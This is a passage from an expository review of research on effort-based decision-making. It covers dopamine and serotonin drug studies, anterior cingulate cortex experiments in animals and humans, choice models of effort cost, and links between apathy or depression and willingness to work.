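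To separate dopamine's effects on motivation and movement, Le Bouc, Rigoux and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Dissection of Dopamine Motor and Motivational Functions in Humans*, combined a model of choice with a model of movement. *Moving, fast and slow*, a review of slowed movement in Parkinson's disease, describes their two tasks. In one, patients earned more money the harder they squeezed. In the other, they chose between an easy option with a low reward and a harder one with a higher reward, and the researchers adjusted the options until they were equally attractive. According to Le Heron and colleagues, medication made patients willing to work harder for a given reward and, separately, made their force rise faster. An increase in force during a task therefore doesn't prove that the reward has become more attractive.

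Experiments with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, suggest that reward also affects how much force people use. In *The role of dopamine in dynamic effort-reward integration*, the drug made people squeeze harder, without noticing, while they pursued large rewards. The article contrasts this with an experiment by Zenon and colleagues, in which levodopa increased force only when squeezing harder earned more.

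Most of these tasks tell people how much force an option requires, but outside the laboratory people often have to learn this for themselves. In *A Selective Role for Dopamine in Learning to Maximize Reward*, Skvortsova, Degos and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of learning in people with Parkinson's disease and concluded that dopamine helps people learn which options bring more reward but not which require less effort. This supports the view that dopamine affects how people process reward rather than effort. But a drug could still change how much people mind effort without changing how well they learn which tasks are hard.

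### Ritalin and the price of mental work

Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine promotes cognitive effort by biasing the benefits versus costs*, studied mental effort in 50 healthy adults using the N-back memory task. Participants each made choices on a placebo, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and sulpiride. Methylphenidate raises dopamine and noradrenaline. Sulpiride blocks dopamine D2 receptors and has little direct effect on noradrenaline, so a similar result with both drugs would suggest that dopamine was responsible.

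The researchers also measured each person's capacity to make dopamine. Participants received a small amount of a radioactive chemical that neurons convert into dopamine, and a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner recorded how fast it built up in the striatum. People with a higher capacity were more willing to do hard memory tasks for money. Both drugs increased this willingness more in people with a lower capacity.

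A higher price for the hard task could still come from a greater weight on money or a smaller weight on effort. To find out which, the researchers tracked participants' eyes as they chose between offers, and analysed their choices with a sequential sampling model. Such a model assumes that evidence for one option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, at which point the person chooses. In its simplest form, the average speed of the build-up is

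v = w₁ΔA − w₂ΔE

where ΔA is the extra money for the harder task, ΔE is the extra effort, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. A positive v means that the evidence tends to build towards the harder task, and a negative v means that it tends to build towards the easier one. If the amounts of money and the difficulty vary independently, the model can estimate the two weights separately. Response times also help, because a cautious person waits for more evidence and so decides more slowly, while a person with larger weights gathers evidence faster.

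Westbrook and colleagues tracked people's eyes while the evidence built up, and found that choices to work were related to a stronger influence of the benefit or cost information people looked at early in the decision. Benefits also had more influence in people with a higher dopamine capacity, and methylphenidate increased that influence. In the equation, dopamine raised w₁. Less noise alone would not produce this result, because it would have strengthened the effects of benefits and costs in the same proportion.

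Where people look is weaker evidence, since they may look at the money because they already lean towards the harder task. Concentrating on the early part of the decision reduces this problem but does not remove it. The scans also compare different people, and those with a high dopamine capacity may differ in other ways. The drug comparison avoids such differences because the same people took both drugs and the placebo.

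In Brown University's *With Ritalin and similar medications, the brain focuses on benefits* (2020), Michael Frank, one of the researchers, said that people with less dopamine tend to dwell on costs and avoid risks, while people with more tend to be impulsive and active. The experiment did not test this broader claim. A later study found no correlation between dopamine synthesis capacity and trait impulsivity, which is some evidence against using personality as a guide to dopamine.

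Methylphenidate may also make doing nothing less attractive. *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure* tested this by having 50 people choose between a mental task and free time, again on methylphenidate, sulpiride and a placebo. Methylphenidate increased choices of the task. A drug that lowers the value of free time can increase choices of work over leisure, as a rise in acceptance bias would, without changing the weight of either money or effort.

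More recent results from the same group point to effort cost. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports a double-blind study of 100 people. According to *Predicting effects of methylphenidate and sulpiride on brain and cognition*, which describes the group's 100-person project, the doses were 20 mg of methylphenidate and 400 mg of sulpiride. Participants first learned how to respond to various images, some in conditions that demanded more memory. In a surprise test afterward, they saw two images at a time and had to pick the one that had brought more reward.

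People can misjudge this comparison because they tend to undervalue rewards that took more mental effort to earn. Methylphenidate weakened that tendency. Participants did not choose whether to work during the test, so the result concerns their memory of past rewards, not how much future effort lowers a reward's value. It still suggests that methylphenidate can reduce the influence of effort, which the benefit weight in the earlier study does not explain.

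### Blocking dopamine and acetylcholine

In *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making*, Erfanian Abdoust, Froböse and colleagues (2024) gave 62 healthy young adults 2 mg of haloperidol, 4 mg of biperiden and a placebo on different days. Haloperidol blocks dopamine D2 receptors, and biperiden blocks M1 receptors for acetylcholine, a messenger that often opposes dopamine in the striatum.

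Participants made 125 choices between two grips that differed in force and pay. They had to perform every grip they chose, at up to 80% of their maximum force, and earned a cent per apple. They chose the harder, better-paid option 79% of the time on placebo, 74% on haloperidol and 82% on biperiden. The parabolic curve fitted their choices better than the linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves, as in several earlier handgrip experiments.

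The researchers then estimated how each drug changed l (which they call κ) and β. On haloperidol, people discounted rewards more steeply for effort and chose less consistently. On biperiden, they discounted less steeply and chose more consistently. The evidence is stronger for the changes in consistency than for the changes in discounting, whose 95% intervals just reach zero for both drugs.

However, multiplying the group averages of β and l suggests another interpretation. Whether effort discounting is parabolic or linear, the weight on reward is β and the weight on effort is β times l.

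| | β (weight of reward) | l | β × l (weight of effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.667 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Haloperidol | 0.578 | 0.115 | 0.066 |
| Biperiden | 0.794 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

On haloperidol, the weight of reward fell by 13% while the weight of effort hardly changed. On biperiden, the weight of reward rose by 19% and the weight of effort by 5%. The changes that Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues describe as changes in effort discounting and noise could therefore be mostly a change in reward sensitivity. This arithmetic doesn't account for the uncertainty in the estimates, and averages can hide differences between people.

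A separate regression by the same researchers supports this reading for biperiden, which increased the effect of reward on choices without clearly changing the effect of effort. The regression is less helpful for haloperidol, which made people choose the harder option less often overall but did not clearly change either effect. The choice model behind the table has no term for a general reluctance to choose the harder option, so any such reluctance would have distorted its estimates of l and β. Haloperidol also made people more likely to switch to easier options as the session went on, but it reduced hard choices even after the analysis accounted for this.

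Haloperidol made participants sleepier, but those who became less alert did not show larger changes in effort discounting or consistency. The drug did not significantly change participants' maximum force or how demanding they found each grip.

In the same sessions, participants chose between €20 immediately and up to €260 after a delay of up to 60 days. Haloperidol made them more patient. At the group's average discount rate, €40 in 60 days was worth about €25 on placebo and €30 on haloperidol. Biperiden had no clear effect on how steeply delay lowered value.

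This is a problem for the idea that blocking dopamine simply makes rewards less attractive, because people should then be less willing both to wait and to work for a larger reward. Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues suggest that dopamine acting on D2 receptors also draws people towards rewards that are close at hand. Blocking the receptors would weaken the pull of the immediate €20 but matter little in the grip task, where both rewards were equally close. They call this explanation speculative. The two tasks also differed in more than the kind of cost, since the delay task always came second and its payments were hypothetical.

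### Effects on learning, and drugs that raise serotonin

Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, found that blocking dopamine can change how effort affects the learning rate, a parameter that most effort studies leave out. The learning rate is how far each new result shifts a person's expectation. The study randomly assigned 42 healthy young adults to a high dose of the dopamine blocker sulpiride or a placebo. Participants repeatedly chose between two options, and had to learn how much reward each one gave while taking into account the effort it required. Effort changed the learning rate on the placebo but not on sulpiride, and people on sulpiride learned less accurately overall.

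This fits the recordings from monkeys and mice in which the dopamine response to a reward was larger after more effort. It also makes choices harder to interpret in tasks that involve learning. Someone who starts avoiding a hard option on a dopamine blocker may mind the work more, or may have formed a different expectation of the reward.

In trials of antidepressants that raise serotonin, the effect more often appears to be on the cost of effort. In a trial that Periche-Tomas and colleagues review, 58 healthy people took escitalopram or a placebo for eight weeks. Those on escitalopram were more willing to squeeze a handgrip for money, and in the fitted model this was explained by a lower effort cost, not greater reward sensitivity. In another study, healthy people who took citalopram for a week became more willing to gather information before deciding, apparently because they minded the mental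 work less.

These results are surprising because similar drugs did not restore lever pressing in rats treated with tetrabenazine, and citalopram on its own reduced pressing. The human trials lasted days or weeks, while many of the rat experiments tested a single dose. The response also varies between people. A week of citalopram increased effort in motivated Parkinson's patients but reduced it in those with more apathy.

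### Agreement on direction, conflict over the cause

In most of the studies, raising dopamine made people more willing to work, and the haloperidol results suggest that blocking dopamine makes them less willing. A change in strength is an unlikely explanation, because maximum grip force stayed the same in both Parkinson's studies that measured it and in the haloperidol trial. The findings conflict on whether dopamine makes the reward count for more or the effort count for less, and the answer may differ between studies.

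For mental work, the best direct evidence is that people give benefits more weight on methylphenidate. Westbrook, Frank and Cools (2021), in *A mosaic of cost-benefit control over cortico-striatal circuitry*, claim more cautiously that, in general, dopamine in the striatum makes people more sensitive to the benefits of mental effort relative to its costs, which could come from a change in either. Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe a result in which Parkinson's medication made patients less inclined to avoid demanding mental tasks even when no explicit reward was on offer. A greater weight on pay cannot change a choice that involves no pay, so the medication must have reduced the effort cost or made something else about the task more attractive.

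Sulpiride is the hardest case to explain, because it blocks dopamine receptors but made people in the 2020 study more willing to do mental work. The usual explanation is that some D2 receptors sit on dopamine neurons and limit how much dopamine they release. Blocking these receptors increases release, while blocking the receptors on other neurons weakens dopamine's effect. *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism on the trade-off* notes that such drugs act mainly on the receptors on dopamine neurons at low doses and on those on other neurons at higher doses. The explanation therefore works only if the 400 mg used in the 2020 study counts as a low dose.

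An even lower dose should then also increase effort. Ohmann, Kuper and Wacker (2020) predicted this in *A low dosage of the dopamine D2-receptor antagonist sulpiride affects effort allocation*. They gave 203 healthy men either 200 mg of sulpiride or a placebo, and the results contradicted their prediction. Their task differed from the N-back study's and some of its rewards were uncertain, so both results may be correct. But unless researchers measure dopamine release, they can attribute an increase in effort to one set of receptors and a decrease to the other.

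The conflicts also matter for treatment. Le Heron (2025) argues that effective treatment of apathy in Parkinson's disease may depend on finding out which part of decision-making is impaired in each patient. For example, a drug that makes patients more willing to work hard for large rewards may do little for someone who no longer finds small rewards worth even a little effort.

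## The anterior cingulate cortex in rats, monkeys and people

Dopamine neurons send fibres to the ACC as well as to the accumbens, but rats do not seem to need dopamine in the ACC to choose to climb a barrier. In *The mesocortical dopamine projection to anterior cingulate cortex plays no role* (2005), Walton, Croxson and colleagues found that rats whose ACC had lost its dopamine chose between the two arms of the maze just as other rats did. Killing the ACC's own neurons usually has a much larger effect.

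### Damage that stops rats climbing

Walton, Bannerman and Rushworth (2002), in *The Role of Rat Medial Frontal Cortex in Effort-Based Decision Making*, used a toxin to destroy the ACC and two neighbouring areas, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex. Before surgery, the rats climbed a barrier for the larger reward on almost every trial. Afterwards, they almost always took the smaller reward, which required no climbing. When the researchers put identical barriers in both arms of the maze, the rats went back to choosing the larger reward, so they could still climb and remembered which arm held more food.

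In 2003 Walton's team traced the effect to the ACC. Rats with damage to the ACC alone took the free reward on nearly every trial instead of climbing 30 cm, while rats with damage to the two neighbouring areas kept climbing. In a memory task, damage to the neighbouring areas made rats worse at learning the rule, but damage to the ACC did not. The change in the ACC group's choices was therefore not a general effect of brain damage.

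In 2006 Rudebeck, Walton and colleagues, in *Separate neural pathways process different decision costs*, compared effort with delay in rats. ACC damage changed how much effort the rats would invest for a reward, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, changed how long they would wait for one. Klein-Flügge and colleagues relate this difference to anatomy. Effort is a cost of the action and delay is a cost of the outcome, and the ACC has strong connections to the motor system that the orbitofrontal cortex lacks.

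Damage to the medial frontal cortex on one side of the brain is enough to change rats' choices about effort. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, the effect was greater when the barrier and the larger reward were on the side opposite the damage. These rats did not generally tend to turn one way. Rats with one-sided damage to midbrain dopamine neurons did, but their choices about effort were normal.

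As in the dopamine experiments, the equal-barrier test does not show why a single barrier now deters the rats. They may mind the climb more, or the damage may have made climbing physically awkward.

### Where the deficit shrinks or disappears

Holec, Pirot and Euston (2014), in *Not all effort is equal*, repeated the barrier experiment and used video to see what the rats did before they reached the food. On the last day of training, the rats that would later lose their ACC climbed for the larger reward on 86% of trials. On the first test day after surgery, they climbed on 24% of trials, while rats that had sham surgery climbed on 82%.

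| First ten trials after surgery | Turned into the barrier arm | Climbed the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| ACC damage | 71% | 7% |
| Sham surgery | 89% | 83% |

Most of the time, the rats with ACC damage set off towards the larger reward and gave up at the barrier. Many put their paws on the wire mesh and backed away. The rats started turning into the other arm first only after repeated trials. Holec and colleagues conclude that the ACC helps an animal continue with a course of action when it meets an obstacle, and does not make the initial choice. They also consider that the damage may cause a subtle motor problem, which the rat notices only when it starts to climb. This is plausible because the ACC sends some fibres directly to the spinal cord. In their experiment, putting equal barriers in both arms did not fully restore normal choices, which they attribute to a habit of taking the easy arm.

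The deficit can fade with practice. In the 2002 experiments, rats with frontal damage became more willing to climb after experience with the task, and also when the rewards changed from four pellets versus two to five versus one. When Holec and colleagues raised the barrier in steps after several days of testing, the two groups' choices did not diverge. They infer that ACC damage matters only when the reward barely outweighs the effort. Their first test fits this poorly, because the larger reward was about 12 times the volume of the smaller one and the damaged rats still refused most climbs.

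ACC damage produced no clear deficit when Holec and colleagues replaced the barrier with a weighted lever. They tested 12 rats with ACC damage and 12 without, none of which had lifted weights before. Heavier weights discouraged both groups equally. In a smaller test with a very heavy lever, four of six damaged rats behaved normally. The other two stopped trying after failing to push the lever all the way down, which again could be a motor problem.

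Studies disagree on whether ACC damage makes rats less willing to press a lever repeatedly. Walton, Groves and colleagues reported in *Comparing the role of the anterior cingulate cortex and 6-hydroxydopamine nucleus accumbens* (2009) that ACC damage made rats avoid the lever that required more presses, while dopamine loss in the accumbens did not. Schweimer and Hauber used both the barrier maze and levers in *Involvement of the rat anterior cingulate cortex in control of instrumental responses*. According to Holec and colleagues, their rats avoided the barrier after ACC damage but still pressed as many times as normal rats before giving up. At least one experiment in mice did not find that ACC damage led to barrier avoidance.

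Silencing the ACC for seconds at a time avoids the recovery and relearning that follow surgery. González, Malvaez and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, made rats' ACC neurons sensitive to light, then silenced them for up to two seconds each time the rats collected a sugar pellet. The rats pressed less and gave up sooner than a comparison group, but collected their pellets just as quickly. The researchers conclude that the ACC keeps an animal working towards a goal without changing how much it wants the reward.

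The evidence comes from six rats with the light-sensitive protein and five without. The six also tended to press less when the light was off (p = 0.09), so part of the difference may have existed already. The light came on while the rats collected the reward, not while they worked for it, so it may instead have changed what they learned from the pellet.

### What neurons and scanners pick up

Kennerley and colleagues (2009) recorded from single neurons in three frontal areas while monkeys chose between options that differed in the size of the reward, its probability, or the work needed to get it. Neurons in all three areas responded to these differences, most strongly in the ACC, where individual neurons often responded to more than one kind of difference. This does not show that the neurons combine reward size, probability and effort into a single net value, because the options in each choice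 differed in only one of them. Holec and colleagues add that later recordings by Hosokawa and colleagues suggest the response to effort may depend on how the monkeys were trained.

Hillman and Bilkey (2010) looked for a signal combining effort and reward by recording from the ACC of rats as they explored two routes that differed in both. The neurons responded more strongly to the route with the better balance of reward to effort. In a second study, the ACC also responded when the drawback was competition with another rat. However, Cowen and colleagues found that rat ACC neurons did not distinguish between options during the choice, and signalled effort only just before the rat exerted it. That timing fits the behaviour of the rats that turned back at the barrier.

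Recordings cannot show whether the neurons influence the choice. Amemori and Graybiel tested this by having monkeys choose between a large reward with an unpleasant puff of air and a small reward without one. Electrical stimulation of one part of the ACC made the monkeys avoid the air puff more often. This is evidence that the region affects decisions that weigh a reward against something unpleasant, but the experiment did not test effort.

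In people, Croxson and colleagues (2009) found that activity in the dorsal (upper) ACC tracked the value of a reward discounted for effort. Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2016) varied the reward and the effort of both options in a choice. Activity in the dorsal ACC and the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, increased with the net value of the chosen option relative to the other. Hu (2021) cites both experiments as evidence that the ACC integrates value to guide decisions about effort.

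Other scans suggest that activity in and around the dorsal ACC tracks effort alone, or rises as an offer's value falls. In the experiment on gripping and switching attention described earlier, activity in the neighbouring dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was strongest for the least attractive offers. A meta-analysis cited in *From movement to motivation*, a 2024 review of exercise and depression, found that effort signals centred on the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, another name for much of the dorsal ACC. The review also cites operations in which patients felt that a challenge was coming when surgeons electrically stimulated this part of the brain.

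### Four explanations of the signal

The simplest account is that the ACC calculates the net value of an action. An animal that couldn't make this calculation would have trouble recognising that a hard climb is worth making.

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) proposed that the region estimates the expected value of control. Control here means effort directed at a task, such as concentrating or resisting a distraction. For each possible strength of control, s, the expected value is

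EVC(s) = Σ P(outcome | s) × V(outcome) − C(s)

The sum multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability at that strength of control, and C(s) is the cost of exerting it. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points. Light concentration costs 1 point and succeeds 40% of the time, moderate concentration costs 3 and succeeds 80% of the time, and intense concentration costs 6 and succeeds 90% of the time. After subtracting the costs, the expected values are 3, 5 and 3, so moderate concentration is best. If a correct answer earns 40 points, the expected values become 15, 29 and 30, and intense concentration is best. This account also subtracts a cost from a benefit, but it covers how much effort to make as well as whether the task is worth doing.

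Kolling and colleagues (2012) instead linked the dorsal ACC to the value of leaving the current options. Their participants could choose between the options in front of them or accept a penalty to search for better ones, much as a foraging animal decides whether to move on. Dorsal ACC activity rose with the value of searching.

The fourth possibility is that the region responds to the difficulty of deciding, as distinct from the effort of the work itself. Deciding is most difficult when two options are almost equally good.

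To see how these accounts differ, suppose a person can accept or refuse each of four offers. Each offer pays 10 or 3 coins and requires effort that lowers its value by the equivalent of 2 or 9 coins. Refusing is worth nothing.

| Pay and effort cost | Net value of accepting | Advantage of refusing | Difficulty of choosing | Effort worth mobilising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 8 | −8 | Low | 2 |
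| 10 and 9 | 1 | −1 | High | 9 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | −1 | High | 2 |
| 3 and 9 | −6 | 6 | Low | 0 |

The last column shows a simplified version of the control account, the only account that predicts different activity for the two offers with a net value of 1. The advantage of refusing is the net value with its sign reversed, so this task cannot distinguish a signal for leaving from a signal that falls as an offer gets better.

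A brain-scanning study, *A neurometabolic mechanism involving dmPFC/dACC lactate in physical effort-based decision-making*, comes close to comparing those two middle offers. The researchers modelled brain activity at the time of choice using the effort and subjective value of the chosen option and the time taken to decide. Activity in the dorsal ACC and neighbouring dorsomedial prefrontal cortex rose with chosen effort even when the model included value and decision time. This separates the control account from accounts based on net value or difficulty, though decision time measures difficulty imperfectly. The researchers interpret the activity as energising the person for the work, but their analysis does not distinguish this from choosing how much control to exert.

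The 2016 handgrip result separates net value from difficulty. A choice is easy when one option is far better than the other, so a difficulty signal should shrink as the chosen option's advantage in value grows. Klein-Flügge and her co-workers found that activity increased with that advantage.

In the original foraging task, decisions tended to get harder as the value of searching rose. To separate the two, Shenhav and others (2014) added cases in which searching was so attractive that the decision became easy again. Dorsal ACC activity fell in these cases, as the difficulty account predicts. Kolling's group has since argued that the region carries a signal for the value of searching that difficulty does not explain.

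The rats that turned back at the barrier are also evidence against the idea that the ACC mainly promotes leaving. If it did, losing the ACC should have made them persist, but they abandoned the climb more often. This argument assumes that the climb was the rats' current option, which is less clear in a maze than in a foraging task.

Some of the disagreement may arise because people evaluate an offer and prepare for the work within seconds. In *Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions supporting effort evaluation*, Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2026) separated the two phases in a brain-scanning study of mental effort. During evaluation, the usual valuation regions responded to high reward and low effort. They conclude that the ACC and subcortical regions play distinct roles in evaluating effort and preparing for it.

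The accounts may also be compatible. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2018), in *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, place the ACC in a system that turns value into action, and argue that one region probably contributes to several processes. *Neurobiological foundations and clinical relevance of effort-based decision-making* (2024), a review of 39 studies, describes the dorsal ACC's role more broadly as monitoring choices to maximise rewards.

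### Why an effort signal does not reveal the cost curve

Activity that rises with effort does not show whether each added unit of effort lowers a reward's value by more than the previous unit did. At forces of 20, 40, 60 and 80% of maximum, effort and effort squared correlate at 0.98, so activity that follows one will seem to follow the other unless the measurements are very precise.

Better measurements alone would not show how cost rises with effort, because nobody knows how the signal depends on cost. Suppose the cost is parabolic, so that doubling the effort quadruples it, but the scanner signal rises with the square root of the cost. Doubling the effort then only doubles the signal, so an accelerating cost produces a straight line. A linear cost could likewise produce an accelerating signal. The activity could also reflect the force a person is about to produce rather than the cost,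 in which case two people might show the same activity although one minds the work far more.

Choices can show the cost of effort in money, a scale that brain activity lacks. If someone will give up 2 pence to avoid one increase in force and 6 pence to avoid the next equal increase, the second has a higher cost for that person. In 2015, Klein-Flügge and colleagues found the shape of their curve by comparing models of people's choices rather than by using brain data. In the 2016 scanner study, a concave value curve also described the activity best. This is evidence that choices and brain signals agree, but it reveals the shape of the cost only if the signal rises in proportion to value.

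### Fronto-motor connections and apathy

A person's willingness to work may also depend on how frontal regions connect to the areas that produce movement. In *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects*, Derosiere, Vassiliadis and colleagues (2025) studied 45 healthy adults with an average age of 25. They examined pathways from the supplementary motor area and the orbitofrontal cortex to the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. Some of these pathways run through the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the accumbens. They did not measure the ACC.

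The researchers measured the connections in two ways. They estimated each pathway's structural strength from brain scans that track the movement of water along nerve fibres. To measure one region's influence on another, they applied a magnetic pulse over a frontal region and a second pulse over the motor cortex 7 or 15 milliseconds later. They then checked whether the first pulse changed the muscle response to the second.

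Participants also filled in an apathy questionnaire and accepted or refused offers of 1 to 20 cents for tensing their right biceps at 20% to 80% of maximum. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's sensitivity to effort and to reward. The table lists the main correlations with structural strength, adjusted for age, gender, depression and loss of pleasure.

| Connection | Apathy | Effort sensitivity | Reward sensitivity |
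|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary motor area to motor cortex | 0.34 | 0.42 | – |
| Supplementary motor area to putamen | 0.33 | – | – |
| Orbitofrontal cortex to caudate | 0.39 | – | – |
| Supplementary motor area to accumbens | – | −0.32 | – |
| Accumbens to globus pallidus | – | −0.41 | −0.42 |

The putamen, caudate and globus pallidus are parts of the basal ganglia. A dash means the researchers reported no significant link. The magnetic pulses gave some support to the orbitofrontal result. People with higher apathy scores showed a stronger excitatory influence of the orbitofrontal cortex on the motor cortex at 15 milliseconds (0.38), but not at 7 milliseconds. People with lower reward sensitivity had weaker inhibition within the motor cortex.

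Apathy scores did not correlate significantly with sensitivity to effort or reward, although apathetic participants accepted fewer of the hardest, best-paid offers (−0.29). These results don't show that a strong link between the supplementary motor area and the motor cortex makes people apathetic by making them more sensitive to effort.

The strength of the connection between the accumbens and the globus pallidus correlated negatively with sensitivity to both reward and effort. Derosiere and colleagues interpret this connection as a place where the brain combines the two, but choice noise could also explain the correlations. Noisier choices reduce both sensitivities, so a connection that is stronger in people who choose less consistently would correlate negatively with both.

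The researchers selected promising connections from a set of 19 and then tested them in the same 45 people, which tends to exaggerate correlations. They also found stronger connections in more apathetic people, but *From movement to motivation* cites evidence that apathy goes with weaker connectivity between the mid-cingulate cortex and the supplementary motor area. Derosiere and colleagues did not examine that connection, so both findings may be correct.

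## Apathy, depression and differences between people

People may turn down work because they have low reward sensitivity (r), high effort sensitivity (c) or low acceptance bias (b). Researchers have mostly expected people with apathy or depression to have a low r or a high c. Derosiere and colleagues found no clear link between apathy and either sensitivity, but they tested only 45 people, too few to detect a weak link. Two larger studies that estimated all three parameters suggest the difference is in acceptance bias instead.

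### A clicking game with 958 players

Mehrhof and Nord (2025), in *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making*, recruited people online to match the UK population in age, sex and history of psychiatric disorder, and analysed data from 958 of the 994 who finished the study. Participants played a game in which an octopus chases shrimp, which they caught by clicking the mouse fast enough for long enough. Each trial offered 2 to 5 points for one of four levels of effort. Players who refused an offer got one point and had to wait as long as the work would have taken.

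After a player accepted an offer, the game made a later one harder or less generous, and after a refusal it did the opposite. Players accepted 77% of the 64 offers on average and completed almost 99% of the challenges they accepted.

Of the nine models that Mehrhof and Nord compared, the best had all three parameters and a parabolic cost. The parabolic curve may have fitted best because of how the researchers set the effort levels. Higher levels required faster clicking and also lasted longer, so the number of clicks rose more and more steeply. The average player managed about 61 clicks in ten seconds at full speed, which gives these workloads:

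| Effort level | Share of top speed | Duration | Clicks required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8 seconds | 15 |
| 2 | 50% | 11 seconds | 33 |
| 3 | 70% | 14 seconds | 59 |
| 4 | 90% | 17 seconds | 93 |

Going from level 1 to level 2 adds fewer than 20 clicks, while going from level 3 to level 4 adds more than 30. Even if every click lowered the reward's value by the same amount, the loss would accelerate from level to level. The result is therefore weak evidence about how value falls as effort rises, though this does not undermine comparisons between players.

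After the game, participants filled in two questionnaires on anhedonia (reduced interest or pleasure) and one on apathy. People with higher scores on any of the three had a lower acceptance bias. The scores did not help predict effort sensitivity or reward sensitivity, although Mehrhof and Nord had expected a link with reward.

Anhedonia and apathy were modestly linked to lower acceptance bias. With every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the slope was −0.11 for one anhedonia questionnaire and −0.10 for apathy. The predicted acceptance bias for people with the highest anhedonia score is therefore only about a tenth of its range below that for people with the lowest.

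Mehrhof and Nord also compared 56 players who met the criteria for current depression with 56 others of similar age and gender. The depressed players again had a lower acceptance bias, and they had a lower effort sensitivity. Their acceptance rate therefore fell less as the work got harder, whereas a greater dislike of effort would make it fall more. Mehrhof and Nord suggest that depressed people may perceive smaller differences between effort levels.

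This comparison was exploratory, and the diagnosis came from an online questionnaire. The researchers also fitted the two groups separately, using a method that pulls each person's estimates towards their group's average, which could have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

### Late risers in the morning

People whose body clocks run late are more likely to have depression, so Mehrhof and Nord examined whether the body clock affects willingness to exert effort. They compared 102 people who naturally sleep and wake early with 95 who sleep and wake late, including some recruited specifically for testing at an inconvenient time of day.

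Late types' acceptance bias was 0.11 lower on the same scale. The difference depended on the time of day. Late types were less inclined to accept offers in the morning than in the evening, while early types showed no clear difference. Each person played only once, so the morning and evening results come from different people.

The late types were 16 years younger on average, and 16% of them met the criteria for current depression, compared with 3% of the early types. Mehrhof and Nord adjusted for age and gender. When they also took anhedonia into account, a late body clock still predicted a lower acceptance bias, and so did anhedonia.

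Late types also had higher reward sensitivity, but people with apathy or anhedonia did not. Two groups can therefore have a similarly low acceptance bias but respond differently when the reward increases.

The time of day when people are tested could distort studies of patients. Suppose a clinic tests everyone in the morning, and late types, who naturally sleep and wake late, are more common among its patients than among its healthy volunteers. The patients will then seem less willing to work than they are later in the day. Testing late types only in the evening could hide a real difference between the groups.

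### Current and past depression

In *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025) used a handgrip and diagnosed depression by interview. They analysed data from 41 people with current depression, 46 who had recovered from it, 36 healthy people with a depressed parent, sibling or child, and 57 healthy people with no such family history. None took psychiatric medication.

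Valton and colleagues used a version of the apple-gathering game that Le Heron and colleagues had used with people with Parkinson's disease. Participants accepted or refused offers of 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples for a three-second squeeze at 20, 40, 60 or 80% of their maximum force. Each of the 16 combinations appeared five times. The researchers predicted that people with depression would accept fewer offers because they would be less sensitive to reward and more sensitive to effort.

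People with current or past depression accepted fewer offers than people who had never been depressed. The average difference was 0.38 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped considerably. If acceptance rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who has never been depressed would accept more offers than one with a history of depression about 61% of the time.

This difference arose partly because the healthy relatives accepted unusually many offers. Both depressed groups accepted significantly fewer offers than the relatives, but neither differed significantly from the healthy people without a family history. So the evidence that current depression lowers acceptance is weaker than the combined comparison suggests.

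To find out which parameter was responsible, Valton and colleagues compared 70 models. The best one had four parameters, because it split effort sensitivity into a linear part and a quadratic part:

log-odds of accepting = b + rA − c₁E − c₂E²

People with current or past depression had a lower acceptance bias, meaning a lower overall tendency to accept offers of reward for effort, than people who had never been depressed (d = 0.39). Reward sensitivity and quadratic effort sensitivity did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.81 and 0.94), and the depressed groups responded to larger rewards and harder work much as the others did.

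As in the clicking game, the fitting method allowed each group its own average for the parameter being compared, which could exaggerate differences between groups. However, the raw acceptance rates, which do not depend on the model, differed by almost the same amount. The researchers found no differences in the two sensitivities, which is more notable because the method could have exaggerated them.

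### Why the linear effort term had to be fixed

Valton and colleagues estimated both effort terms in an earlier group of 67 healthy volunteers. In the patient study, they estimated only the quadratic term and fixed the linear term at the volunteers' average, −15 in their notation. In the patient data, the two terms traded off, and estimates of the linear term covered a limited range.

The trade-off arises because E and E² are almost perfectly correlated at these forces. With E as a fraction of maximum force, E² is within 0.04 of E − 0.2 at all four levels. An analyst can therefore lower the quadratic term, raise the linear term by the same amount and adjust the acceptance bias, with almost no change in the predictions. The table gives the amount that effort subtracts from the log-odds in two such models. In the second, the bias is 0.4 higher to offset the change in the effort terms.

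| Force | 4E + 6E² | 6E + 4E² − 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| 60% | 4.56 | 4.64 |
| 80% | 7.04 | 6.96 |

The models never differ by more than 0.08, so their predicted chances of acceptance differ by at most two percentage points. Eighty choices from one person are too few to tell which model is correct. If the analyst estimates both terms anyway, noise in the data can produce a large linear term for one person and a large quadratic term for another, even though both people mind effort equally.

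Fixing the linear term removes this problem, but the study then cannot show whether depression changes that term. Fixing it probably did not hide a large difference in effort sensitivity. If the linear term had really been higher in depressed people, the model would mostly have given them a higher quadratic term, and the groups hardly differed in that. But the model would also have given them a slightly lower acceptance bias, so the estimates of effort sensitivity and acceptance bias are not fully independent.

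### What a low acceptance bias might mean

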